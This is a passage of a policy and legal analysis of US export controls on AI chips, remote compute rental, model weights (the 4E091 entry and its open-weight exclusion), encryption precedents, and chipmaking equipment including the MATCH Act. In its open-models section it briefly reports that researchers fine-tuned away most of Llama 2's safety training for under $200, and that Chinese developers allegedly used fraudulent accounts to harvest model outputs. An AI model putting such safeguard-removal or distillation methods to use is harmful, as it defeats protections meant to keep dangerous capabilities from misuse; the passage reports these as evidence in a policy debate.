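The rule gives the five governments a reason to cooperate. When BIS reviews applications, it will consider how well each country's export controls work and how closely its officials cooperate with BIS. The Commerce Department says countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. The week before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.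 These disclosures could help BIS find large clusters, but they would not show who is renting them.

BIS also tightened its controls on chips that Chinese companies design and have foreign factories make. Factories now need a license to ship certain advanced chips anywhere in the world unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorized". Only designers from Taiwan and two groups of mostly allied countries can qualify. Holland & Knight warns that this leaves out Israel, whose chip designers will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

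### Can BIS license a rental?

BIS has clear authority over new shipments of chips because they are exports. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) says BIS treats remote access as a form of diversion, with the same risks as sending the chips to China. Disagreeing with that policy is no reason to doubt BIS's authority to adopt it.

Chips already abroad are a harder case. The EAR define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, so BIS can argue that renting a cluster to ByteDance is a transfer even though no chip moves. But BIS's 2009 letter treated computing capacity as a service outside the EAR. WilmerHale said the new rule appears to extend BIS's authority to services by companies outside the United States, and inferred from BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act that the agency once thought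 it needed new legislation.

BIS could answer that the new rule covers the machine, while the 2009 letter was about the service. An export license for a machine tool can depend on what work its owner does for other people, and nobody would say the government was licensing that work. This argument is reasonable for a data center that buys new chips or takes on a large Chinese customer, but much less convincing for the 90-day deadline, where neither the chips nor the customer has changed.

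BIS's most contested claim is that the control in § 744.23 "is not, and has never been limited" to chips that a Chinese company receives or uses itself. BIS bases this reading on the phrase "for an entity", which dates from October 2023. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable". Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) likewise says that the earlier rules "arguably" did not prevent remote access.

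The wording gives BIS's reading some support. Chips can be "for" a company that never takes delivery, and a server order placed with one Chinese customer already in mind fits the phrase well. But for three years BIS did little to suggest that it read the rule this way. Its May 2025 policy statement treated training models for Chinese companies as a red flag (summarized by Mondaq), although on BIS's present view, a seller would already have needed a license if a Chinese company was renting most of the data center, whether or not anyone suspected a military use. BIS could address remote access plainly, since its January 2026 conditions for H200 licenses mentioned it expressly (Federal Register, 2026).

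All of this would help a company accused of an old violation argue that it had no fair warning, though it doesn't prove that BIS's interpretation is wrong. BIS is nonetheless asking companies that broke the older rule, as BIS now interprets it, to report themselves. A data center operator that applies for a license within the 90 days has to tell BIS about its Chinese customers, and if one of them uses more than half of the capacity, the application may serve as evidence that somebody exported the chips illegally. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before disclosing anything.

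The courts may not settle these disputes soon. The export control statute exempts BIS's decisions from the usual judicial review of agency actions, so a company would probably have to show that BIS exceeded its legal powers, or wait until BIS tried to punish it. Companies can more easily ask BIS to change the rule, which is an interim rule open for comment until January 19, 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method for adding up linked data centers as issues for companies to raise.

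## Model weights: the 2025 control and the exclusion of published models

A Chinese company that cannot buy or rent enough chips to train a frontier model could still run one if it obtained the weights. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule added model weights to the Commerce Control List for the first time, as entry 4E091. The entry did not cover open models, but the capability of the best open models helped determine which closed models needed a license.

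### What 4E091 covered

The entry applied to closed-weight models trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS used training compute as a stand-in for ability, and its rule explains how to count it. Each weight takes about two operations as a piece of training data passes forward through the model, and about four more as the training algorithm works backward to adjust the weight. This gives:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × amount of training data

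A language model's training data is measured in tokens. A model with a trillion weights that uses all of them on every token would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) put the threshold at roughly double the compute of the most advanced models of the time, so no existing model needed a license. BIS considered a lower threshold pointless because weaker models were already stored on servers around the world and foreign developers had their own.

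Developers often train a new model on text that an older model wrote, and BIS wanted to stop them from using this practice to stay under the threshold. Suppose a lab trains a closed model with 9 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on unpublished text from an older closed model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. Because more than a tenth of the training used such text, the lab would have to add the older model's training compute, bringing the total to at least 1.4 × 10^26. If the older model's weights were public, the lab would add only the operations used to generate the text.

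Exporters needed a license to send the weights to any country. BIS would normally refuse applications for recipients based outside the United States and the 18 allied destinations, because a thief needs to copy weights only once. Companies from the allied group could use a license exception if they stored the weights securely, even in a data center in Brazil or India. The control also covered weights that a foreign company trained abroad on controlled chips, so a French developer could have needed American permission to send its own model to a Brazilian bank.

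Under the EAR, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. This would have been a serious problem for American AI labs, which employ many foreign researchers. BIS therefore exempted employees of companies based in the United States or the allied destinations. Perkins Coie notes that the exemption covered only "permanent regular employees", which would leave out many contractors and visitors.

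BIS also put no new restrictions on using a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer send questions to a model on the developer's servers. It wanted foreigners to benefit from the best models without getting the weights.

### How open models raised the threshold

Besides published weights, 4E091 excluded closed models trained with less compute than a developer would need to match the best published model using the most efficient published methods. The effective threshold was therefore 10^26 operations or that amount of compute, whichever was larger.

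Suppose a company publishes a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and that another developer could match it with 2 × 10^26 using the best published methods. The threshold for closed models rises to 2 × 10^26. A closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 no longer needs a license, while one trained with 2.5 × 10^26 still does. If someone later publishes a method that can match the company's model with 1.2 × 10^26, the threshold stays at 2 × 10^26, because BIS did not want better algorithms to bring a model back under control.

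BIS reasoned that nobody would have reason to steal a closed model if they could download a better one for free. But the rule compared models by training compute, and the best open models need surprisingly little. DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025, a week after the rule took effect. R1 came close to OpenAI's closed model o1 in mathematics and coding. V3, the model R1 was built on, took only about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Since DeepSeek had described most of its methods, the compute needed to match R1 was probably far below 10^26 operations, and its release would not have moved the threshold. A closed model that was worse than R1 but took 10^26 operations to train would still have needed a license.

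Exporters could work out the threshold from official guidance or ask BIS to classify their model. The guidance was to draw on the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, which would have had to decide which open model was the best and how much compute it would take to match it. Benchmarks often rank models differently, and few outsiders could estimate the compute.

A closed product built on an open model also stayed outside 4E091 unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the threshold, whichever was higher. In the example above, the threshold is 2 × 10^26, so a company could add 5 × 10^25 operations of private training to the open model and export the result freely. The regulation bases the 25% on the threshold calculation, although Perkins Coie describes it as a share of total training. The rule's introduction gives the fixed number as 2 × 10^25, apparently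 by mistake.

These exclusions gave developers a reason to publish their models' weights. The French developer could not easily sell a copy of its largest model to the Brazilian bank, but it could put the same weights on the internet, where anyone, including the bank, could download them.

### What counts as published

The exclusion for open weights follows from a general principle of the EAR. Software and technology count as "published", and fall outside the regulations, once they are available to the public without restrictions on further sharing. Posting a file on a public website is enough. The principle protects scientific journals and open-source software, and reflects the fact that a license requirement does little good once anyone can get the item.

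Some open-weight licenses fit this definition imperfectly. Meta lets people redistribute its Llama models under conditions that include a list of forbidden uses and a separate license for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. An exporter could argue that these conditions limit how people use the weights but not whether they can share them, though no court appears to have ruled on this argument.

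BIS can also make exceptions to the principle, and it has done so for encryption software and for some files that let a machine produce a gun. The gun exception, made in 2020, covers files that are ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool, even if someone has posted them online. BIS could probably have written a similar exception for weights, but it would then have had to defend a limit on publication in court, as it had tried to do with encryption.

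### Bernstein and Junger

Until 1996 the State Department treated strong encryption as a munition. In 1994 it let the engineer Phil Karn export a printed book on cryptography but not a disk containing source code from the same book.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the human-readable text that programmers write. The State Department told him he needed a license, and he sued in 1995. In May 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled for him, two to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas. The license requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get the government's permission before they speak. American courts accept prior restraints only with strict safeguards, but this one gave officials almost unlimited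 discretion, set no firm deadline for the final decision and did not provide for court review.

The majority said that its ruling was narrow and that not all software is expressive. It did not decide whether object code, the version that a computer runs, has the same protection. The full court later agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the decision, and then the government changed the regulations. A judge dismissed what was left of the case in 2003.

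Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department, which had taken over most encryption controls by then, told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but needed a license for the electronic version. He lost in the trial court, which regarded the programs mainly as working devices. In April 2000 an appeals court disagreed and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

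But the appeals court said judges should consider what the code does. The government can regulate conduct that is partly expressive if it has a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than necessary. Because the regulations had changed, the court sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the encryption controls passed this test.

Neither case produced a lasting ruling that export controls on published software are unconstitutional. Together they made such controls risky to defend, but that is a weaker precedent than supporters of open models sometimes suggest.

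### The retreat on encryption

The government was already loosening its controls on encryption exports when the courts ruled. In the early 1990s, American companies could easily export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits. An *n*-bit key has 2^*n* possible values, so each added bit doubles the work of guessing it. In late 1996, President Clinton moved most encryption products from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, which let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop ways for the government to recover keys. In the summer of 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that supported Bernstein's lawsuit, built a machine that could find a 56-bit key in less than three days. Later that year, the government dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products.

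In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export consumer encryption products with keys of any length to almost every country after a single technical review. Programmers could post encryption source code online if they notified the government, which most of them have not had to do since 2021.

The courts contributed to this change, but commerce probably mattered more. American software companies were losing sales to foreign companies that sold strong encryption. Online shopping also needed secure connections, so weak products were bad for American customers as well. The weak versions did lasting harm. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could force many modern websites to fall back on the short keys of the export era.

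BIS has never given up the legal theory behind the old controls. Under the EAR, encryption software is still controlled "because of its functional capacity", not because of any information it contains. The list still covers encryption with symmetric keys longer than 56 bits, although mass-market products are exempt from most of the restrictions once classified. BIS could apply the same theory to weights, which matter mainly because of what a computer can do with them.

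### Are weights speech?

Bernstein wrote Snuffle himself, but an algorithm sets the billions of numbers in a model's weights, and a researcher cannot learn an idea by reading them. In this respect weights resemble object code, and the Bernstein majority did not decide whether the First Amendment protects object code. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at Minnesota, argued in *Lawfare* in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights.

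There is a reasonable case that free-speech law protects the publication of model weights. Researchers publish weights so that others can check their results, and a field of research tries to work out what the numbers represent. A court might also find that a developer's choice of data and training goals gives a model some expressive content. Even if weights are not speech, a ban on publishing them would hinder people who want to study and discuss them.

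A court would most likely apply a test like the one in Junger's case. In 2001 another appeals court took a similar approach to a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It accepted that the program was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did. A narrow limit on models with a demonstrated ability to help build biological weapons might survive that test. A ban based only on a training threshold of 10^26 operations would be harder to defend, because compute is only a rough guide to danger.

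The licensing procedure could be a bigger problem than the numbers. If BIS had applied 4E091 to publication, the control would have affected more people than a developer outside the company's home market, because posting the weights online would have sent them everywhere, including places where BIS normally refused permission. The Bernstein majority objected to broad discretion with weak judicial review, and courts still have little power to review BIS's decisions. Congress could fix this by setting clear standards and a deadline for decisions, and by giving developers a right of appeal.

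### BIS's reasons for sparing open models

BIS explained the exclusion without relying on the First Amendment. It said that it generally left open weights alone, and that their benefits outweighed their risks "for now". In its view, small research groups could use open models to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies could build products that the large developers lacked the expertise to make, such as translation tools for particular languages. Governments and independent researchers could also examine the models for dangers themselves.

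BIS also thought the risks were still small. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones because they used less compute and their developers lacked some of the closed labs' methods.

The exclusion of published models drew on a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications policy. NTIA examined how much risk open weights add beyond that from closed models, search engines and other existing tools. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for warning signs and be ready to act.

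Supporters of open models also argue that if American developers stop publishing, companies elsewhere will build on Chinese models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 accepted this argument and encouraged American developers to release open models. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta publishes the Llama models, has argued that China would steal closed models anyway, so keeping them closed would mostly deprive everyone else of them. Meta benefits when outside developers build on Llama, but whether China would steal closed models does not depend on Meta's motives.

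Critics answer that a developer can fix a closed model or cut off a dangerous customer, but cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Users can also remove the safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid most of the safety training in Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with one graphics chip and less than $200.

There is also some evidence of military interest. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at an institute of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an older Llama model for military intelligence. This shows that an open license does not stop an army from using a model, but the researchers used a small model and little data, so it is unclear whether the army gained much.

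BIS promised to watch for heightened risks and act if they appeared. The strongest objection to BIS's position is that the evidence that would justify a control may come from a model that is already public, at which point BIS can restrict only later models. Waiting for evidence works well for chips, because BIS can still restrict the next shipment.

### How far behind are open models?

BIS's judgment depended partly on how far open models trailed closed ones. Estimates of the lag vary with the method:

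| Epoch AI's estimate | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best open and best closed models on several benchmarks | 5 to 22 months |
| October 2025 | Open models and the frontier on a combined index of benchmarks | About 3 months on average |
| January 2026 | Chinese models and the American frontier on the same index | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 |

The January 2026 estimate compares countries, but it also roughly measures how far open models lag behind closed ones, because nearly all the leading Chinese models were open and the leading American ones were closed. The October estimate included American and European open models, which may be why its lag was shorter.

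All three figures may understate the real gap. Developers can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks, and closed labs use their newest models internally before they release them. In September 2025 the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones most clearly in software engineering and cybersecurity, skills that matter more for security than those many academic tests measure. An average over several years is also a poor guide to the gap in any particular month.

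BIS was therefore right that open models were weaker, but the gap was probably months rather than years. The gap matters because some developers were already worried about what their closed models could do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with a product in July. If open models lagged by seven months, ones with about the same general ability would have been available around the start of 2026, and anyone could have removed their safeguards.

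This does not prove that those open models were dangerous. Both companies acted as a precaution, and a model can match another's average score while being weaker in biology. Before OpenAI published its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained a version to be as harmful as possible and reported that even this version did not reach the company's threshold for high biological risk. Such tests are better evidence of danger than either the lag or training compute, but 4E091 did not require them.

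A short lag also weakens the case for controlling closed weights. If a foreign army can download an equally good model seven months later, a control can delay it by at most seven months. BIS's design made most sense with a lag of several years, when controlling closed weights would achieve much more and excluding open models would do little harm. By 2026 both parts of the design looked worse, because the control offered a shorter delay and the exclusion left more powerful models uncontrolled.

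### After 4E091

The control went unenforced from May 2025, but a year later Pillsbury still advised exporters to check whether their weights fell under it. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, had used several times 10^26 operations, which would put it above the control's threshold.

The November 2026 rule removed both 4E091 and the provision for foreign-made weights, according to National Law Review (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), discusses chips and servers and gives no separate reason for dropping the control on weights. According to Cooper, BIS complained in 2025 that the whole Diffusion Rule would "stymie American innovation". This applied much more obviously to the worldwide chip licenses than to the control on weights, which affected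 a few large developers.

Closed weights no longer have their own entry on the control list. Unless another entry covers a model, it is probably in EAR99, the category for items that the list does not name. An American developer can send EAR99 items to most countries without a license. It still needs one for heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran, for most companies on the Entity List, and for customers it knows will use the model for weapons of mass destruction or certain military purposes. Published weights remain outside the EAR.

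One restriction on weights remains in the licenses for H200s and similar chips bound for China. According to Baker McKenzie, if the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must verify that weights trained on the chips will not go to users not named in the license, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and publishes many of its models. Read literally, the condition could stop it from publishing a model trained on licensed H200s, since publication would give the weights to everyone. BIS would then be restricting open weights through a chip license, after declining to restrict them directly. BIS probably did not intend this, and it would be hard to prove which chips trained a particular model.

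In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would go further by banning exports of AI technology to China and imports from it. Critics feared it could make downloading DeepSeek's models a crime. The bill has not become law.

The government's June 2026 directive to Anthropic restricted foreigners' use of models on the company's own servers, which BIS had deliberately left out of 4E091. The restriction is hard to reconcile with BIS's 2014 opinion on software run from American servers. The directive also had much wider effects than 4E091 would have had, because a developer can keep its weights private without turning away customers.

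There is, however, a security argument for controlling access. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect millions of its models' answers as training data. A developer that does this gets some of a model's abilities without its weights and can then publish the resulting model. But requiring a license for all foreigners is a blunt way to stop this, since the accounts Anthropic described already hid who controlled them.

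## Chipmaking equipment: exemptions for allied suppliers, maintenance and older tools

China would not need to buy or rent foreign chips if its own factories could make enough good ones. Those factories depend on machines from five companies: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States.

A factory makes a chip by building up dozens of layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For a typical layer, a deposition machine lays down a thin film, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it with light, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film. Other machines, many of them made by KLA, check for defects. A factory that lacks one kind of machine cannot make up for it with more of another.

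Equipment may be the strongest point of control because there are few machines to watch. ASML sold 131 immersion lithography machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, whereas BIS approved more than 879,000 chips for China in six months. The machines are also very hard to smuggle, and they need constant upkeep. Representative Brian Mast said that without such tools "China can't make their own chips" (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026)). Huawei's manufacturer already makes AI chips on machines it bought from abroad, so his statement describes what would happen if controls worked.

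### How older machines make advanced chips

The finest pattern a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its lens:

smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The factor k depends on the factory's process but cannot go below 0.25. Immersion machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers and put water under the lens, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. The smallest half-pitch they can print is therefore about 36 nanometers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, so EUV machines can print much finer lines.

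Despite its name, a 7-nanometer chip has lines with a half-pitch of about 20 nanometers. An immersion machine can still make one if the factory splits each fine pattern across several exposures. This takes up to 34 patterning steps, compared with nine with EUV, according to Tom's Hardware. Each extra step takes time, and small errors in aligning the exposures ruin chips.

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, makes 7-nanometer chips on ASML's immersion machines. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* argues that China cannot effectively go below 7 nanometers without EUV, while TSMC has moved on to 2 nanometers. The EUV ban therefore limits how good Chinese chips can be, and the rules on immersion machines affect how many China can make.

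### The December 2024 rule

The October 2022 controls stopped American companies from supplying or servicing China's most advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron were subject mainly to their own governments' rules. In December 2024 BIS extended its jurisdiction to many foreign-made tools through two new foreign direct product rules. One covers listed advanced tools sent to any buyer in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The other covers a longer list of tools, but only when a transaction involves one of 16 companies that BIS marked on its Entity List, including several SMIC affiliates.

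As written, both rules apply very broadly. Covington explains that a listed tool can fall under them if it contains a single chip from a factory that uses American-designed equipment. Almost every chip factory uses such equipment, and almost every modern tool contains chips. BIS told exporters to treat a single chip in a tool as a warning sign that the company-specific rule applies.

BIS then exempted the most important suppliers. Exporters in more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, do not need an American license for tools that the country-wide rule would otherwise cover. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not among those countries. The company-specific rule makes similar allowances, but for most tools they also depend on the exporter's nationality, so an American toolmaker's factory in Malaysia can need a license where Tokyo Electron's would not.

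BIS exempted allied countries because their governments would apply their own controls. But Covington says the country-wide exclusion is available to either listed countries or countries with equivalent controls, so a listed country keeps its exemption even if its rules are weaker than BIS's. The American rule puts little pressure on the Dutch government to match it. Fortune (2024) reported that ASML told investors the effect on its machines would depend on whether the Dutch government adopted similar controls.

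Dutch rules on the sale of new machines match US rules fairly well. The Netherlands has controlled ASML's newer immersion models since 2023. Since September 7, 2024, it has also required a license for two older ones, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, which Washington had licensed until then, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. Japan has required licenses for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, without naming China as the target. The rules differ more on which Chinese companies may buy equipment and who may service the machines they already have.

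### What China bought

Chinese companies legally bought $38 billion of equipment from five toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to a House investigation reported in ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*. TrendForce (2025) reported that China accounted for 44% of 2024 revenue at Tokyo Electron, 42% at Lam, 41% at KLA, and 36% at both ASML and Applied Materials.

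American companies thus depended on China about as much as their foreign competitors did. But the investigators found that ASML and Tokyo Electron substantially increased their sales to restricted Chinese companies as Washington tightened the rules for American toolmakers (The Standard's *US report says European giant, others sell to Chinese military-linked companies*). This is the best evidence that the allied exemption moved some business from American toolmakers to foreign ones.

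China's share of ASML's sales has since fallen. It was 29.1% in 2025, and the company expects about 20% in 2026, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). Controls explain only part of the decline. Chinese buyers had stocked up in 2024 before the rules tightened, and demand for AI chips has raised ASML's sales elsewhere.

### Memory chips and companies left off the list

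The December 2024 rule also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another beside an AI processor. BIS set the limit by memory bandwidth density:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area of the stack in mm²

A high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stack needs a license for China if its bandwidth divided by its area exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimeter. A recent HBM3 stack with a bandwidth of 819 GB/s and an area of roughly 110 square millimeters reaches about 7.4, and BIS said the limit covered every HBM stack then in production.

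A license exception lets American and allied companies ship stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) directly to a site that packages memory with processors, if the stacks' bandwidth density is below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. This avoids disrupting manufacturers that package older products in China. A more important exclusion covers memory already inside a finished chip, to which BIS applies the limits for processors. Nvidia could therefore keep shipping the H20, which contains 96 gigabytes of HBM, for four months after BIS restricted the same memory sold separately.

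BIS added 140 names to the Entity List at the same time but left out ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), as Bloomberg had reported it would. CXMT is China's leading maker of DRAM, the kind of memory used in HBM. BIS had therefore cut China off from foreign HBM without blacklisting the Chinese company best placed to replace it. CXMT was still subject to a separate end-use control, which covers tools for any Chinese factory that makes advanced DRAM. But a seller had to know what the factory made, which is harder to establish than whether a company is on a list.

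Restricting factories individually caused similar trouble. In October 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis described two SMIC buildings, only one of them restricted, that were joined by a bridge for carrying wafers. Supporters of tighter controls worry that companies will buy machines for older plants and later move them to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

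### Older immersion machines

BIS separates immersion machines mainly by overlay, which measures how accurately a machine lines up one exposure with the last. Machines accurate to within 1.5 nanometers fall under the country-wide controls. ASML's NXT:1980i, accurate to about 1.6 nanometers, faces lighter controls that cover only sales to particular companies and advanced factories. BIS chose the lighter controls because such machines also make ordinary chips, so it considered requiring a license for every buyer in China unwarranted.

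That reasoning holds for chips in cars and washing machines, but the difference between 1.5 and 1.6 nanometers is a poor guide to what a factory can make. According to Wccftech's *ASML Will Now Require Dutch License To Ship Older Chip Machines*, ASML has advertised the 1980i for splitting patterns across several exposures. The Dutch trade minister cited increased security risks from technological developments when she introduced the September 2024 license requirement. Even so, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* reports that Chinese companies could import advanced immersion machines unless they were specifically restricted.

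About 70% of the immersion machines that ASML sold in 2024 went to China, according to a CNAS report summarized by TrendForce. If ASML sold about as many that year as in 2025, China received around 90. By a rough calculation, one 1980i could expose enough wafers for about 420,000 working AI chips a year, twice the number of Ascend 910Bs projected for 2025 in the estimate cited by Moolenaar's side. The 1980i can expose 275 wafers an hour. At half that speed, it would make about 1.2 million exposures a year, enough for 35,000 wafers that each need 34. The calculation assumes that 60 large AI chips fit on a wafer and that a fifth of them work.

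A real factory would not run this way, because it uses different machines for different layers and makes many products. Even so, low yields and a shortage of HBM seem to limit Chinese AI chip output more than the number of immersion machines does. A ban on new immersion machines would slow future expansion and make replacements hard to get, but it might have little effect on AI chip output for several years. What happens to the installed machines could affect output sooner.

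### Parts and components

Chinese companies need foreign parts both to repair imported machines and to build their own. BIS requires a license to send parts on the Commerce Control List to China for making certain chipmaking equipment. Many ordinary parts are not on the list, and many foreign-made ones are outside American jurisdiction. A temporary general license also exempts some less sensitive equipment and parts from the license requirement.

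A Chinese toolmaker can therefore buy some components abroad while it learns to make the rest. Representative Michael Baumgartner's bill to close this and other gaps mentions electrostatic chucks, which hold the wafer in place, as well as light sources, optics, lasers and certain radio-frequency power generators. Cutting off such parts would hurt China's toolmakers more than a ban on complete machines, which protects them from foreign competition.

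Repairs also require parts. The laser in an immersion machine wears out, and ASML's subsidiary Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton usually supplies the replacement. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes parts as a bigger problem for China than labor, but notes that the Chinese company RSLaser might offer a substitute and that unauthorized suppliers are common in the industry.

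### Servicing installed machines

American toolmakers are not allowed to service machines in China's advanced factories. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service machines there, including models they could no longer sell to the same customer. Their engineers work at the factories full time, calibrating machines and replacing parts.

The gap is partly legal, because a Dutch engineer who adjusts a machine is providing a service, like a cloud company renting out chips. General Prohibition 10 forbids servicing an item if the engineer's employer knows it was exported illegally, but most of ASML's machines reached China legally. BIS can control American-made parts and software updates more easily than the engineer's work.

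Estimates of how much China depends on this servicing differ widely. According to TrendForce's summary, CNAS's sources thought that China's immersion machines, which need routine maintenance from ASML about every six months, would degrade sharply within a year without it. ChinaTalk reports similar predictions but doubts that the factories would stop. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire many of their field engineers in China, and those engineers could join the chipmakers for higher pay.

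Both could be partly right. Local engineers can do familiar repairs, but they would lose access to the manufacturer's specialists, software and tested parts. Machines would break down more often and line up exposures less accurately, which matters most for chips that need 34 patterning steps. Production of AI chips would probably be affected before production of car chips. None of these estimates shows how many AI chips would be lost, so claims that a servicing ban would end Chinese production are still guesses.

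### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It would tell the administration to negotiate first and impose American controls on allied suppliers if negotiations failed. The House text changed considerably within three weeks, as a comparison of U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) with U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) shows:

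| | Introduced April 2 | Substitute for April 22 committee meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match US controls | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Servicing at restricted Chinese factories | License required, with a policy of denial | License required |
| Immersion lithography | All machines, whatever their overlay | All machines, whatever their overlay |
| Cryogenic etching machines | Named | No longer named |
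| Huawei and Hua Hong, a Chinese chipmaker | All their factories | Only factories that make advanced chips |

If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to control its equipment directly or restrict the American components inside it. Equipment would be covered if it contained any American content or a chip presumed to come from American technology. An ally could get the controls on its exports lifted by adopting matching controls of its own. Both versions exclude existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an.

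The two versions also define a "chokepoint" tool differently. Both start with equipment that China does not make in volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The April 2 text fixes that comparison at the date of enactment. The substitute does not, so its list could shrink as Chinese toolmakers improve. It therefore resembles Moolenaar's rolling limit for chips and would be just as hard to keep up to date.

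The Senate bill kept the 150-day deadline and the policy of refusing licenses for servicing. By early December, negotiators had decided that toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban, according to Eastland. They did so while preparing to put the Act in the annual defense bill. The size of this concession depends on how BIS reviews applications. The House substitute says that servicing applications should face "the same standard", right after a clause that presumes denial for exports. This could mean that BIS should usually refuse them, or only that American and allied governments should treat them alike.

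Both House texts of the Act expire after five years, and until then a license requirement for servicing with no fixed review policy leaves each administration considerable discretion. These provisions weigh against ChinaTalk's argument that the Act would make equipment controls almost impossible for a future president to reverse.

### Objections from the Netherlands and ASML

The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States deciding what a Dutch company may export. Its foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A week later, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing that his government was trying to stop the Act from passing.

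The bill's supporters answer that the present arrangement is unfair to American companies and defeats the purpose of the controls. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) describes the bill as closing an "allied gap". The bill would give allies months to write their own rules, and the United States exempted them in 2024 on the understanding that they would do so. The fairness argument is strong for servicing, where the rules plainly treat American and allied companies differently. ChinaTalk says servicing in China brings in as much as 25% of a toolmaker's income, but this may be an overstatement, since ASML expects all its Chinese business to make up only about 20% of sales in 2026.

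The Dutch complaint also matters in practice, because BIS relies on Dutch officials to inspect ASML's exports and share what they find. Those officials may be less helpful if Washington overrides their decisions. ASML could hardly ignore American controls, since Cymer makes its light sources in California. The threat of those controls would probably make the company comply, but it would somewhat weaken the cooperation that makes diversion easier to detect.

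ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that more restrictions would make China develop competing machines faster. ASML has an obvious interest in this argument, since IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of its sales are at risk. But Chinese toolmakers are making progress. SMIC has been testing a domestic immersion machine since September 2025 and hopes to use it on production lines from 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined*. The Financial Times compared the machine to the NXT:1950i, which ASML introduced in 2008. ChinaTalk considers Chinese etching and deposition machines much closer to the best foreign ones than Chinese lithography machines are.

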